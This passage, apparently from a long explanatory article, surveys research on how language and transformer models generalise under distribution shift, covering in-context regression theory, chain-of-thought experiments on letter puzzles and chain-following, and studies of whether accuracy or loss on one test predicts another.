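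Varying the covariance during training doesn't fix the problem for this network. In the one-number case, the model can only multiply the average of xy by a stored constant, and no constant is right for every variance. When Zhang and colleagues drew the variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best constant was ⅓. With that constant, the prediction is right only when the variance is 3, and on average it is a third of the true value.

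Larger networks do better. The same researchers trained transformers with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on inputs of 20 numbers. Networks trained on inputs with one fixed covariance handled randomly varying covariances of similar size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied covariances helped, though at nine times the variance the networks still did worse than least squares. The networks' error also jumped when a prompt was longer than any in training. The researchers suspect this happened because training never adjusted the numerical codes that mark the later positions in the prompt.

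### How varied must the training tasks be?

The linear-attention model handles any linear task because its formula cannot favour some tasks over others. A larger network can learn which tasks are common and rely on that. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested when this happens. They used tasks w of length 1, which lie on a sphere, and trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers the whole sphere. The inputs had the same distribution in training and testing.

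With ten numbers per input and 50 examples per prompt, models trained on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks from their own part of the sphere and got worse outside it. Models trained on angles above about 120° did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the training region. The change came at about 135° when the outputs were noisy and also when they were yes-or-no labels.

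Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at about 120°, and so did networks trained on inputs with different numbers of dimensions. The share of possible tasks seen in training does not explain this threshold. An angle of 120° covers 75% of tasks in three dimensions and 94% in ten, and 105° wasn't enough in ten dimensions even though it covers 78%. The ten-dimensional result is also limited in scope, since training left out only 6% of tasks, though these were the ones least like the average training task.

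The success is still surprising, because the best strategy for the training distribution would not produce it. A predictor restricted to values of w within 120° of the centre can at best use the nearest allowed task. For a task at 175°, the nearest is 55° away and gives an average squared error of 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The networks generalised because they did not fully use what the training data implied about w.

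Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on angles up to about 90° then beat least squares on tasks from their own region, because training had already narrowed down the likely values of w.

Models also need enough separate training tasks to generalise. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks spread over different angles. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even from the same region. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region generalised only within it. Models needed many tasks spread over a wide angle to generalise everywhere. When the researchers restricted the directions of the inputs instead of the tasks, they found a similar but less clear-cut change at about 105°.

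Other experiments have had less success. Goddard and colleagues cite one in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks, and suggest that the type of shift matters as well as the amount of variety.

### What the proofs guarantee for new tasks

Let P and Q now be the distributions of tasks in training and in use. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, compare a trained transformer with the ideal predictor for P. The ideal predictor considers every task that P can produce and gives more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. Their bound is

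excess error under Q ≤ 4R √(A · E) + 2G

Here the correct outputs lie between −R and R, apart from noise. E is how much worse the transformer does than the ideal predictor under P, and G is the ideal predictor's error on tasks from Q. A is the average squared density ratio from importance weighting, now taken over tasks.

If R is 1 and E is one millionth, the first term is 0.007 when P and Q are bell curves one unit apart and 0.36 when they are three units apart. A is about 3,000 times larger for the second pair, so dividing E by 3,000 would bring that pair's first term down to about 0.007. A large enough network trained on enough tasks can make E as small as desired, so better training on P can compensate for any shift with a finite A.

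The same proof covers tasks that differ in difficulty, such as estimating smooth and rough curves. Smooth curves are easier to estimate, and a transformer trained on a mixture of both learns them from fewer examples, even when the prompt doesn't label them as smooth. For curves in one dimension, ten times as many examples reduce the error bound by a factor of 4.6 at smoothness level 1 and 7.7 at level 4. As long as the density ratio has an upper limit, even a method that knew Q could not improve on these rates.

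These results assume that the distribution of inputs stays fixed and that P can produce every task in Q. They don't establish how large the network has to be. Ma and colleagues write that fine-tuning may still help when the support shifts, the shift is large, the network is small or there is too little training data. So their theory explains robustness within the range of the training tasks, but not why some networks generalised beyond 120°, which the ideal predictor would not do.

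*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for transformers that learn from tables of data in the prompt. If the training tasks cover the new ones, the shift multiplies the error bound by at most a constant factor. Developers of such models can generate artificial training tasks, so they have some control over what P covers.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, do without overlap. They treat each task as a distribution of input–output pairs and measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between tasks. The distance W(P, Q) is then the smallest average distance that tasks have to move to turn P into Q. For a given model,

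|R_P − R_Q| ≤ C · W(P, Q)

The constant C depends on how quickly the loss and the model's predictions can change as the prompt changes. Because a task here includes its inputs, the bound also applies to input shifts.

The bound holds even for the linear-attention failure. Suppose y = x, and inputs are ±1 in training but ±2 in use. The model makes no errors in training, but for a query of 2 it predicts 8, an error of 6. Each input–output pair has moved by √2, or about 1.4, and C is about 13.7 for values in this range, so the bound allows an error of up to about 19. A model can therefore fail badly after a modest shift even when its error is bounded in proportion to the shift. In a deep network C can be much larger, because the layers' constants multiply.

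More training on P doesn't shrink this term, unlike the shift term in Ma and colleagues' bound. Liu and colleagues also have a term that shrinks very slowly as the number of examples in the prompt grows. With 20 input numbers and one output, halving that term takes about two million (2²¹) times as many examples, unless the data have a simpler structure.

### Unfamiliar inputs and forgetting

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, restored the softmax and studied input shift in a single attention layer. Their inputs come from a list of K vectors at right angles to one another, which we can think of as K different words. Each word in the prompt comes with a value, the query repeats one of the words, and the correct answer is its value. The model therefore only has to look up the matching word. The share of attention that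 goes to it is

exp(α) / (exp(α) + Σ exp(β))

where α is the score for the match, and there is one β for each of the other words.

The lookup can fail even when the query exactly matches a word in the prompt. If the new words are at right angles to all the training words, every score is zero and the model averages the K values. With four words, its average squared error is 0.75, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The model has learned to compare vectors only along directions that varied in training. It also fails on a query that points in the average direction of the training words, even though every new word in this second case is a combination of training words. During training, the scores for each query always add up to zero, so the average direction contributes nothing to a match.

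Fine-tuning on the new words repairs the lookup, but it can improve or worsen performance on the old words. In the case Deng and colleagues analysed, where each new word overlaps only with its own old counterpart, the match score of an old word never falls, but the scores of the wrong words may rise too. In an example with two words, one is unchanged and the other's new version has an overlap of −0.5 with its old version. If fine-tuning raises the new version's match score by 1, the old version's match score rises by 0.25 and the score of the wrong word rises by 0.5, so attention to the right word falls. The unchanged word may gain enough to offset this. In simulations, performance on the old words got worse overall when the overlap was close to −1 and improved when it was slightly negative or positive.

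Deng and colleagues also looked for these patterns in BERT, a 2018 language model. They trained it on sentence pairs from fiction and tested it on other genres. Error rose with distance from fiction for government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, but not clearly for travel writing. On a more distant dataset, the error fell, rose and fell again. These results support the idea that distance alone does not determine the error. But BERT was trained as an ordinary classifier, with no solved examples in the prompt, so the tests are only weak evidence about in-context learning.

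### From regression to language models

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different shifts and different networks. Goddard et al. and Ma et al. changed the tasks but kept the inputs the same, a shift that linear attention also handles. Linear attention fails when the inputs change because it has to store a number that it should calculate from the prompt. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that a deeper network can do some of that calculation, but only if its training inputs varied enough to make the calculation useful.

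For a language model, a task shift might be a request to sort complaint letters into a company's own categories, with ten sorted letters in the prompt. An input shift might be the same request with letters in a script that was rare in the training text. The theory gives some reason to expect more errors on the second request, and that extra examples won't always fix them, but it doesn't predict how many more. Today's language models have many layers and were trained on numbers of every scale, so there is no reason to expect them to be wrong by a factor of four when the variance quadruples. No one knows how to measure the angle between two writing tasks either, so the 120° threshold has no known equivalent in text.

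Ma and colleagues give one example with ChatGPT. They told it that "Cat" goes with 10 and "Fish" with 25, then asked for the number that goes with "Bird". ChatGPT replied that two examples did not determine the rule. With two more, it found the rule, which is to multiply the number of letters by the first letter's place in the alphabet and add one, and correctly answered 9. This illustrates how harder tasks need more examples, but a single conversation can't confirm the predicted rates.

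Real prompts may also mix examples that follow different rules. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) tested this with regression prompts in which w changed after the twelfth example. Every model's error jumped at the change, and models without information about its timing recovered more slowly. A model given the timing in advance did almost as well as least squares applied only to examples that followed the current rule. When the new w was roughly the opposite of the old one, such a model also used the old examples. A company's prompt might contain old decisions followed by a few made under a new policy. Stating the date of the change would give a language model the same kind of information, though the experiment did not test whether a language model would use that information as well.

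## Can language models reason on problems unlike their training problems?

A language model can learn what a task is from solved examples in its prompt, but many tasks take several steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Early users got this behaviour by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now also train models to do this, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

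A chain of thought can break an unfamiliar question into familiar steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add. The model was not trained on 7 × 26, but it can write 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. Each of these steps is within the support of the training distribution, even though the original question is not.

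The drawback is that a wrong line changes all the questions after it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues show that the resulting error stays bounded, grows in proportion to the number of steps or grows exponentially, depending on how stable the steps are. Suppose, for illustration, that each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the error from earlier steps by a fixed factor. After 20 steps, the total is 0.02 if the factor is ½, 0.2 if it is 1, and about 66 if it is 1.5.

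Their theory takes the rule for breaking up the question as given. A language model has to learn that rule from its training data as well, and it may learn one that works only for the training problems.

### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues tested this with DataAlchemy, an artificial world with two main operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each question gives a string and a list of operations, usually two. For "APPL, rotate, shift", the model should write NCCY, note that "shift" remains, and answer CCYN.

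Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on such examples and counted a response as correct only if the whole chain matched. Models scored 100% on pairs of operations from their training data. When trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%. They scored 0% when every operation in the test was new.

Scoring the reasoning steps and the answer separately shows what went wrong. The last three rows use a third operation, "reverse", which turns APPL into LPPA.

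| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs of rotate and shift | rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three pairs of rotate and shift | shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate, shift | shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| The other three pairs of shift and reverse | shift, shift | 7% | 10% |
| The other three pairs of shift and reverse | reverse, reverse | 100% | 9% |
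| shift, reverse | reverse, shift | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the models did the first operation correctly but chose the wrong second one. A model trained only on "rotate, shift" made the same kind of mistake. When asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC but then shifted it to get HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP. Even the 0.01% score seems to be a coincidence. Zhao and colleagues noticed that rotating and shifting ANAN both give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%) have this property, so a model that always chose the wrong second operation would get the same score.

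The third row shows the opposite mismatch. The models applied the operations in the order they had learned instead of the order in the question, but still got every answer right because rotation and shifting commute (either order gives the same result). Checking only the final answers would have suggested perfect generalisation. Shifting and reversing don't commute, and in the last row the models got no answers right.

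Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. One of them, given the five-letter string IGLLQ, produced a four-letter answer. Models trained only on two-step problems also failed on problems with one step or three. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, accuracy fell steadily with more changes, and insertions usually lowered it the most. Some of these edits changed the problem as well as its format. For example, deleting one of two operations leaves a one-step problem with a different answer.

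### Is the reasoning a mirage?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is pattern matching rather than logical inference, and call it a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments show that a model can write fluent, partly correct steps without having learned the procedure. Their broader conclusion depends on whether the training data was sufficient for the models to learn it.

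They had none for wholly new operations. A model trained only on "shift, shift" has no information about what "rotate" does, and the question doesn't explain it. As in the rubbish-collection example, no human or machine could do better than guess.

The test on new pairs is fairer, because the models had seen both operations. But suppose the missing pair is "rotate, rotate". In training, "rotate" as a first step was then always followed by "shift", so the data fit both the intended rule, which is to read the second instruction, and the rule "after rotating, always shift". The models apparently learned to always shift. That is a real failure to generalise, but the three training pairs gave no evidence against that rule. The video models of Kang and colleagues also did badly on new combinations after seeing only a few, and much better after seeing many.

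The commuting operations are a smaller problem. They explain how a model could get the right answer through the wrong steps, but the tests with "reverse" show that removing this coincidence doesn't fix the models' failures. Those tests used at most three pairs in training, so they don't settle whether more variety would have helped.

Fine-tuning was more encouraging, because the models adapted quickly once examples of the new pair made up about 0.00015 of the data. That share of the hundreds of thousands of possible four-letter strings is about 70. So few examples can't cover all the strings, so a model that learns the new pair from them must be reusing much of what it has already learned about the operations, though Zhao and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar strings, and mostly on those close to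 the new examples.

Goedecke, in a direct reply to the paper, doubts that such a toy example supports broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues did also test two models that had already learned from ordinary text, after fine-tuning them on the letter puzzles:

| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
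|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| New operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32% | 10% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Neither greater size nor pretraining on language prevented the failure. However, the fine-tuning was long and narrow, with 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in all. This would train almost any network to treat every problem as having exactly two steps. The questions also used arbitrary labels for the operations without defining them. The results are therefore good evidence of what narrow fine-tuning does to a language model, but they don't show how the model would have performed on a puzzle whose rules were explained in the prompt.

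### More operations and longer chains

A later experiment gave a model more variety. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on strings of six symbols. They used five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. At each step the model wrote out the current string and the operations still to come. The researchers kept the total number of training steps about the same and varied the length of the chains:

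| Training chains | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 3 steps, answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

A model trained on three-step chains reached 79% accuracy on nine-step chains. A model trained to give only the answer reached 5%, so most of the accuracy came from writing out the steps.

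In another test, similar to DataAlchemy's new pairs, the researchers removed one operation from every multi-step training chain and kept it only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation removed. Some test problems may not have contained that operation. If the test drew the five operations at random with equal probability, about 13% of the nine-step chains would have lacked it. Even if the model solved all of those, it would still have had to solve at least 62% of the rest.

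This is strong evidence against the claim that chains of thought never carry over to new combinations. It doesn't replicate DataAlchemy, because Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a large body of text, which probably included examples of reversing and substituting. Zhao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model had the same kind of earlier training and failed, so the training examples are the more likely cause of the difference. But the two experiments also used different operations and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training examples.

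Liang and colleagues also explain why correct steps can be enough. Let Rᵢ be the average loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct, and suppose each step consists of k tokens. The model always writes the token it considers most probable. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most ½, so it contributed a loss of at least log 2. Averaged over the step, that is at least (log 2)/k. The probability of an error at step i is therefore at most kRᵢ / log 2. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step goes wrong, so over T steps

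P(wrong answer) ≤ (k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

With 10 tokens per step, nine steps and an average loss of 0.001 on each, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 13%. The training data needn't include any complete nine-step chain, but the model must have a low loss on each step as it appears in the new problem, with all the surrounding text. If the steps themselves have shifted, the bound needs an extra term for each.

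The results suggest that they had shifted. Assuming that errors were independent and never cancelled out, the model trained on single steps had a per-step success rate of 97% on three-step problems but only 85% on nine-step problems. More steps alone don't explain that drop. One plausible cause is the list of remaining operations, which was longer at the start of a nine-step problem than any list in training. But removing that list and the current string from the start of each written step lowered average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85% to 68%.

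The condition about surrounding text may also explain part of DataAlchemy's result. When the models had to rotate a second time, they had already encountered "rotate" as a second step in training, after "shift". A model that used only the latest string and the remaining instruction would have succeeded. But a transformer can use everything in its context, including the first instruction, which in training was enough to predict the second.

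### Rewarding only the final answer

These experiments trained models to copy worked solutions. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leaves the model to find its own steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when this produces a procedure that works on longer problems.

The task involves two separate chains of n points, joined by arrows. The model receives a starting point and all the arrows, in any order, and has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always do this in one step, but a single layer is enough if the model can write out intermediate points. The model could follow the arrows directly or wander back and forth until it reached the end, and both strategies earn the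 same reward.

They proved that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the arrows, provided some of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The required training time grows roughly as the square of n. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

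The easy problems matter because small improvements in the model change its reward on them. Before training, the model sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it did so on 20% of its steps, it would stay on the right chain for four steps in 41% of attempts, but for 40 steps in only about one attempt in 7,500. After a random jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end. A slight improvement in each step therefore has almost no effect on the reward for a long problem.

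In an experiment with chains of 12 points, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer only on problems that needed at most four steps. It solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven steps, and always by following the arrows. The researchers also dropped most of the simplifying assumptions behind the proof. So a transformer can learn a procedure from short problems and apply it to longer ones.

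The shift was otherwise mild. Every prompt in training and testing contained two chains of 12 points, so only the number of steps changed, and each step was the same kind of lookup. Generation also stopped automatically when the model reached the end of either chain, so the model did not have to stop on its own, which was one of the things DataAlchemy's models got wrong.

Ran-Milo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Each problem had 15 variables that could be 0 or 1, defined by equations in a shuffled order, such as "x₅ = x₇ + x₁₄". The difficulty was the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the requested variable. The test problems had 14 dependencies in a row, and guessing would be right half the time. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy, while training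 on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 14 gave 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 9 gave 91.6%, though it contained no problems as long as those in the test. With a Llama model of similar size, the three figures were 50.2%, 99.3% and 98.6%.

The training data had to include a range of problems that led from short ones towards long ones. A language model trained on three levels of difficulty scored 96.8% when the levels included easier problems and 52.9% when all three were hard, so the benefit didn't come just from having several levels. Training only on very easy problems also failed to prepare the model for the hard ones.

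Here, deliberately making the training distribution differ from the test distribution improved performance, which would not be expected if error simply rose with distance from the training data. The equations still followed one simple pattern, so the experiment shows generalisation to longer problems of a known kind. It doesn't test whether reinforcement learning helps with an operation the model has never encountered.

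### New theorems and new training methods

Frontier models have solved problems much harder than letter puzzles. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reports that an internal version of its Astra model solved ten open problems, in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so readers don't have to trust the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

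These results can't be copies of answers in the training data, because nobody had found the answers before. They also rule out the strongest version of the mirage claim, because written reasoning that only looked plausible would fail a check of every step.

Another OpenAI model solved a problem in combinatorial geometry that Paul Erdős often discussed in his lectures. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who found the answer surprising and praised the way the solution applies tools from algebraic number theory. Those tools already existed, so the solution resembles the 7 × 26 example on a far larger scale. Each step might have been close to something in the training data, even though the theorem was new and no mathematician who tried had found the combination.

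A new result can therefore be close to P. The published proofs don't show how far they are from P, because determining that would require access to the training data and a meaningful way to measure distance between arguments. They also don't establish a success rate, because OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve (Willison, 2026).

Models have done less well at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Recent frontier models achieved at best 15% of that method's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

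This test controls for one kind of familiarity, because the models hadn't read the paper. But the method builds on previously published ideas, so it could be close to the training data and still be hard to find. A model might fail because the ideas are too unfamiliar, or because it chooses poor experiments, misreads noisy results or gives up on a good idea too early. A test with a single target method also provides little evidence of how performance changes with distance from the training data.

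AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents a similar difficulty. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Mathematics and AI research differ both in how familiar the problems are and in how easily a model can tell that it has made progress, so better results in mathematics don't show that its open problems are closer to the training data.

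A direct test would have to vary how far the problems are from the training data while keeping length, difficulty and feedback the same. DataAlchemy lets researchers vary this distance because its training data are fully known. For example, they could train models on 5, 50 or 500 combinations of operations and test them all on the same unseen combinations, with every operation defined in the prompt. For a frontier model, the developer could search the training data for the closest match to each step of a successful proof, then do the same for failed attempts at problems of similar difficulty.

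## Does performance on one distribution predict performance on another?

Testing many models on both an old distribution and a new one can show whether scores on the first predict scores on the second, even when nobody can measure how far the new problems lie from the training data. Researchers first did this with image classifiers. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted classifiers' accuracy on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a new one. Most classifiers lay close to a single line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Anyone who knows the line can predict a classifier's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the old one.

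Taori and colleagues used the distance above the line as a measure of robustness, which they called effective robustness. Suppose the line is

new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 18 points

A classifier that scores 90% on the old test and 81% on the new one is on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. A classifier that scores 80% and 76% does worse on the new test, but its effective robustness is 6 points because the line predicts only 70%. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this research and reports that most changes to a model or its training did not affect robustness, and that only more diverse training data had a significant benefit. Consistent with this, much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from the drawings and paintings among its training images.

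A simple example shows how a line can arise. Suppose a conditional shift reverses the correct answers to a random 20% of yes-or-no questions. A classifier that used to be right with probability a is now right with probability

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

so all classifiers lie on a line with a slope of 0.6. If the shift reverses half of the answers, the line is flat and every classifier scores 50%. If it reverses all of them, the slope is −1 and the best classifier on the old test becomes the worst on the new one. The old score predicts the new one perfectly in all three cases, but it's a good reason to choose a classifier only in the first.

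A close fit can also be an artefact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether American adults earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on people from other states. When the classifiers learned from a language model's numerical summaries of the data, many gave the same answer for everyone, which could make the correlation between states look stronger than it was. For example, suppose four working classifiers score 79%, 81%, 80% and 80% in one state and 72%, 72%, 71% and 73% in another, so that the correlation is zero. Now add four classifiers that always answer "under $50,000", which is right for 60% of people in the first state and 50% in the second. A straight line through all eight explains more than 99% of the variation, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the four that work.

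### From one loss to another

Researchers who study language models usually compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss here is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a real text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and code, and found that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law:

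L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on P could reach on those datasets with unlimited size and data, so L_x − E_x is the part of the loss on x that more training could still remove. K sets the scale of the corresponding part of the loss on y. The exponent κ determines whether progress on x brings more or less progress on y as the model improves.

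For example, let E_x be 2, E_y be 1 and K be 1:

| Loss on x | Loss on y if κ = ½ | Loss on y if κ = 1 | Loss on y if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.50 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When κ is 2, most of the gain on y comes early, and the last improvement on x lowers the loss on y by only 0.06, compared with 0.50 when κ is ½.

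Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on web text with little or no code had diminishing returns on code, so κ was above 1. On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1. They suggest that material like the test questions may be rare in the training data, so only larger or longer-trained models learn it.

E_y reflects the lasting increase in loss from a shift. Even a perfect model of P has a higher average loss on data from Q than a perfect model of Q, by KL(Q‖P), and neither a bigger model nor more data from P removes this gap. In the experiments, the lowest loss that models could reach on a new dataset was often substantially higher than the loss from training on that dataset directly, even for two seemingly similar mixtures of data. A loss-to-loss law can therefore be very accurate even when the performance it predicts is poor.

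### What changes the curve?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one model design and one training recipe, so their results don't show which choices the curve depends on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each setup they collected 200 to 800 checkpoints and fitted a curve. They then changed one feature of the setup, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether these fell on the same curve.

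Changing the training data moved the curve the most. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually made little difference. So did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a design that uses a running internal state instead of attention. Model size, the amount of text a model can process at once, and the settings of the training algorithm had little or no effect.

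A larger model usually reaches a lower loss on both datasets, but it does so by moving further along the same curve. Two models trained on the same data to the same training loss should have similar test losses, whatever their design. Developers have to change the data to get a lower test loss at a given training loss, which is the equivalent of effective robustness.

Changing the training data likely moves the curve partly because it changes how closely the data resembles the test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models did better on test questions whose vocabulary was more common in the training text.

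The evidence has limits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with around 420 million parameters, though they also included some existing models. They couldn't train every combination of data, tokenizer and design. One group of existing models departed noticeably from the expected curve, perhaps because those models used the same weights to read tokens as to predict them. All nine tests were multiple-choice, while people mostly use language models to write longer answers.

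The test loss measured only the probability of the correct answer's text, not how many questions a model got right. If training raises that probability from 1% to 5% but raises the probability of a wrong answer from 2% to 10%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0 nats, but the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Something similar happened on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where Mamba's loss followed the curve closely but its accuracy never rose above chance.

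### Two models with the same score

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test also tends to do well on others. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model learned from at most 128 examples, taken from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested it on seven other datasets. These are some of the accuracies after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs, where guessing would give 50%:

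| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 are within two points of each other on SNLI and on MNLI. But OPT is 16 points better on SciTail, which consists of science sentences, and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "Anna outlived Boris" and "Boris outlived Anna". A model that relied on shared words could do well on many ordinary pairs but fail on these. Such reliance may be why OPT did no better than chance on PAWS, though the experiment didn't test for the cause. All four sizes of OPT scored between 48% and 51% on PAWS, so a larger model wouldn't obviously have helped.

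Comparing final scores can hide such differences, because models that are better at the familiar task tend to do better on most other tests too. Boglioni and colleagues removed this common factor with partial correlation. They measured each model's accuracy repeatedly during fine-tuning and predicted its accuracy on each unfamiliar test from its accuracy on the familiar one. Then they checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one unfamiliar test also tended to do better than predicted on another.

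In an invented example with four checkpoints, the predicted accuracy is 10 points below the familiar score on test A and 20 points below it on test B.

| Checkpoint | Familiar test | Test A | Test B | A minus prediction | B minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 38% | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 52% | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 62% | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 68% | +2 | −2 |

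The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.94 because both rise during training. The partial correlation, which uses only the last two columns, is −1, so whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

In the real experiments, the partial correlations had no consistent pattern. Some pairs of tests had a strong positive correlation and others a negative one, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models and didn't clearly depend on the training dataset.

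Individual correlations warrant caution because successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of separate models, and some strong correlations could be due to chance. The study also covered only one task, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the models had encountered the test sets in their original training. But the large difference between OPT and OLMo2 on PAWS doesn't depend on any of the correlations.

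These results are compatible with the smooth curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In the invented example, the familiar score predicts both of the others to within two points, even though the errors in those two predictions are perfectly negatively correlated. Training a model from scratch takes it from predicting text very poorly to predicting it well, and this improvement dominates any comparison between losses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also averaged the loss over their tests in the main comparisons, which smooths out differences between tests. Boglioni and colleagues removed the general improvement and looked at each test separately. Many rules are also consistent with 128 examples, so two models may learn different ones.

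A curve fitted to many models helps predict roughly how well a bigger training run will do. It helps much less when a company is choosing between two models with similar scores. The company should test both on data from its own deployment distribution Q.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In late 2026, the same question came up in a debate over how to limit AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

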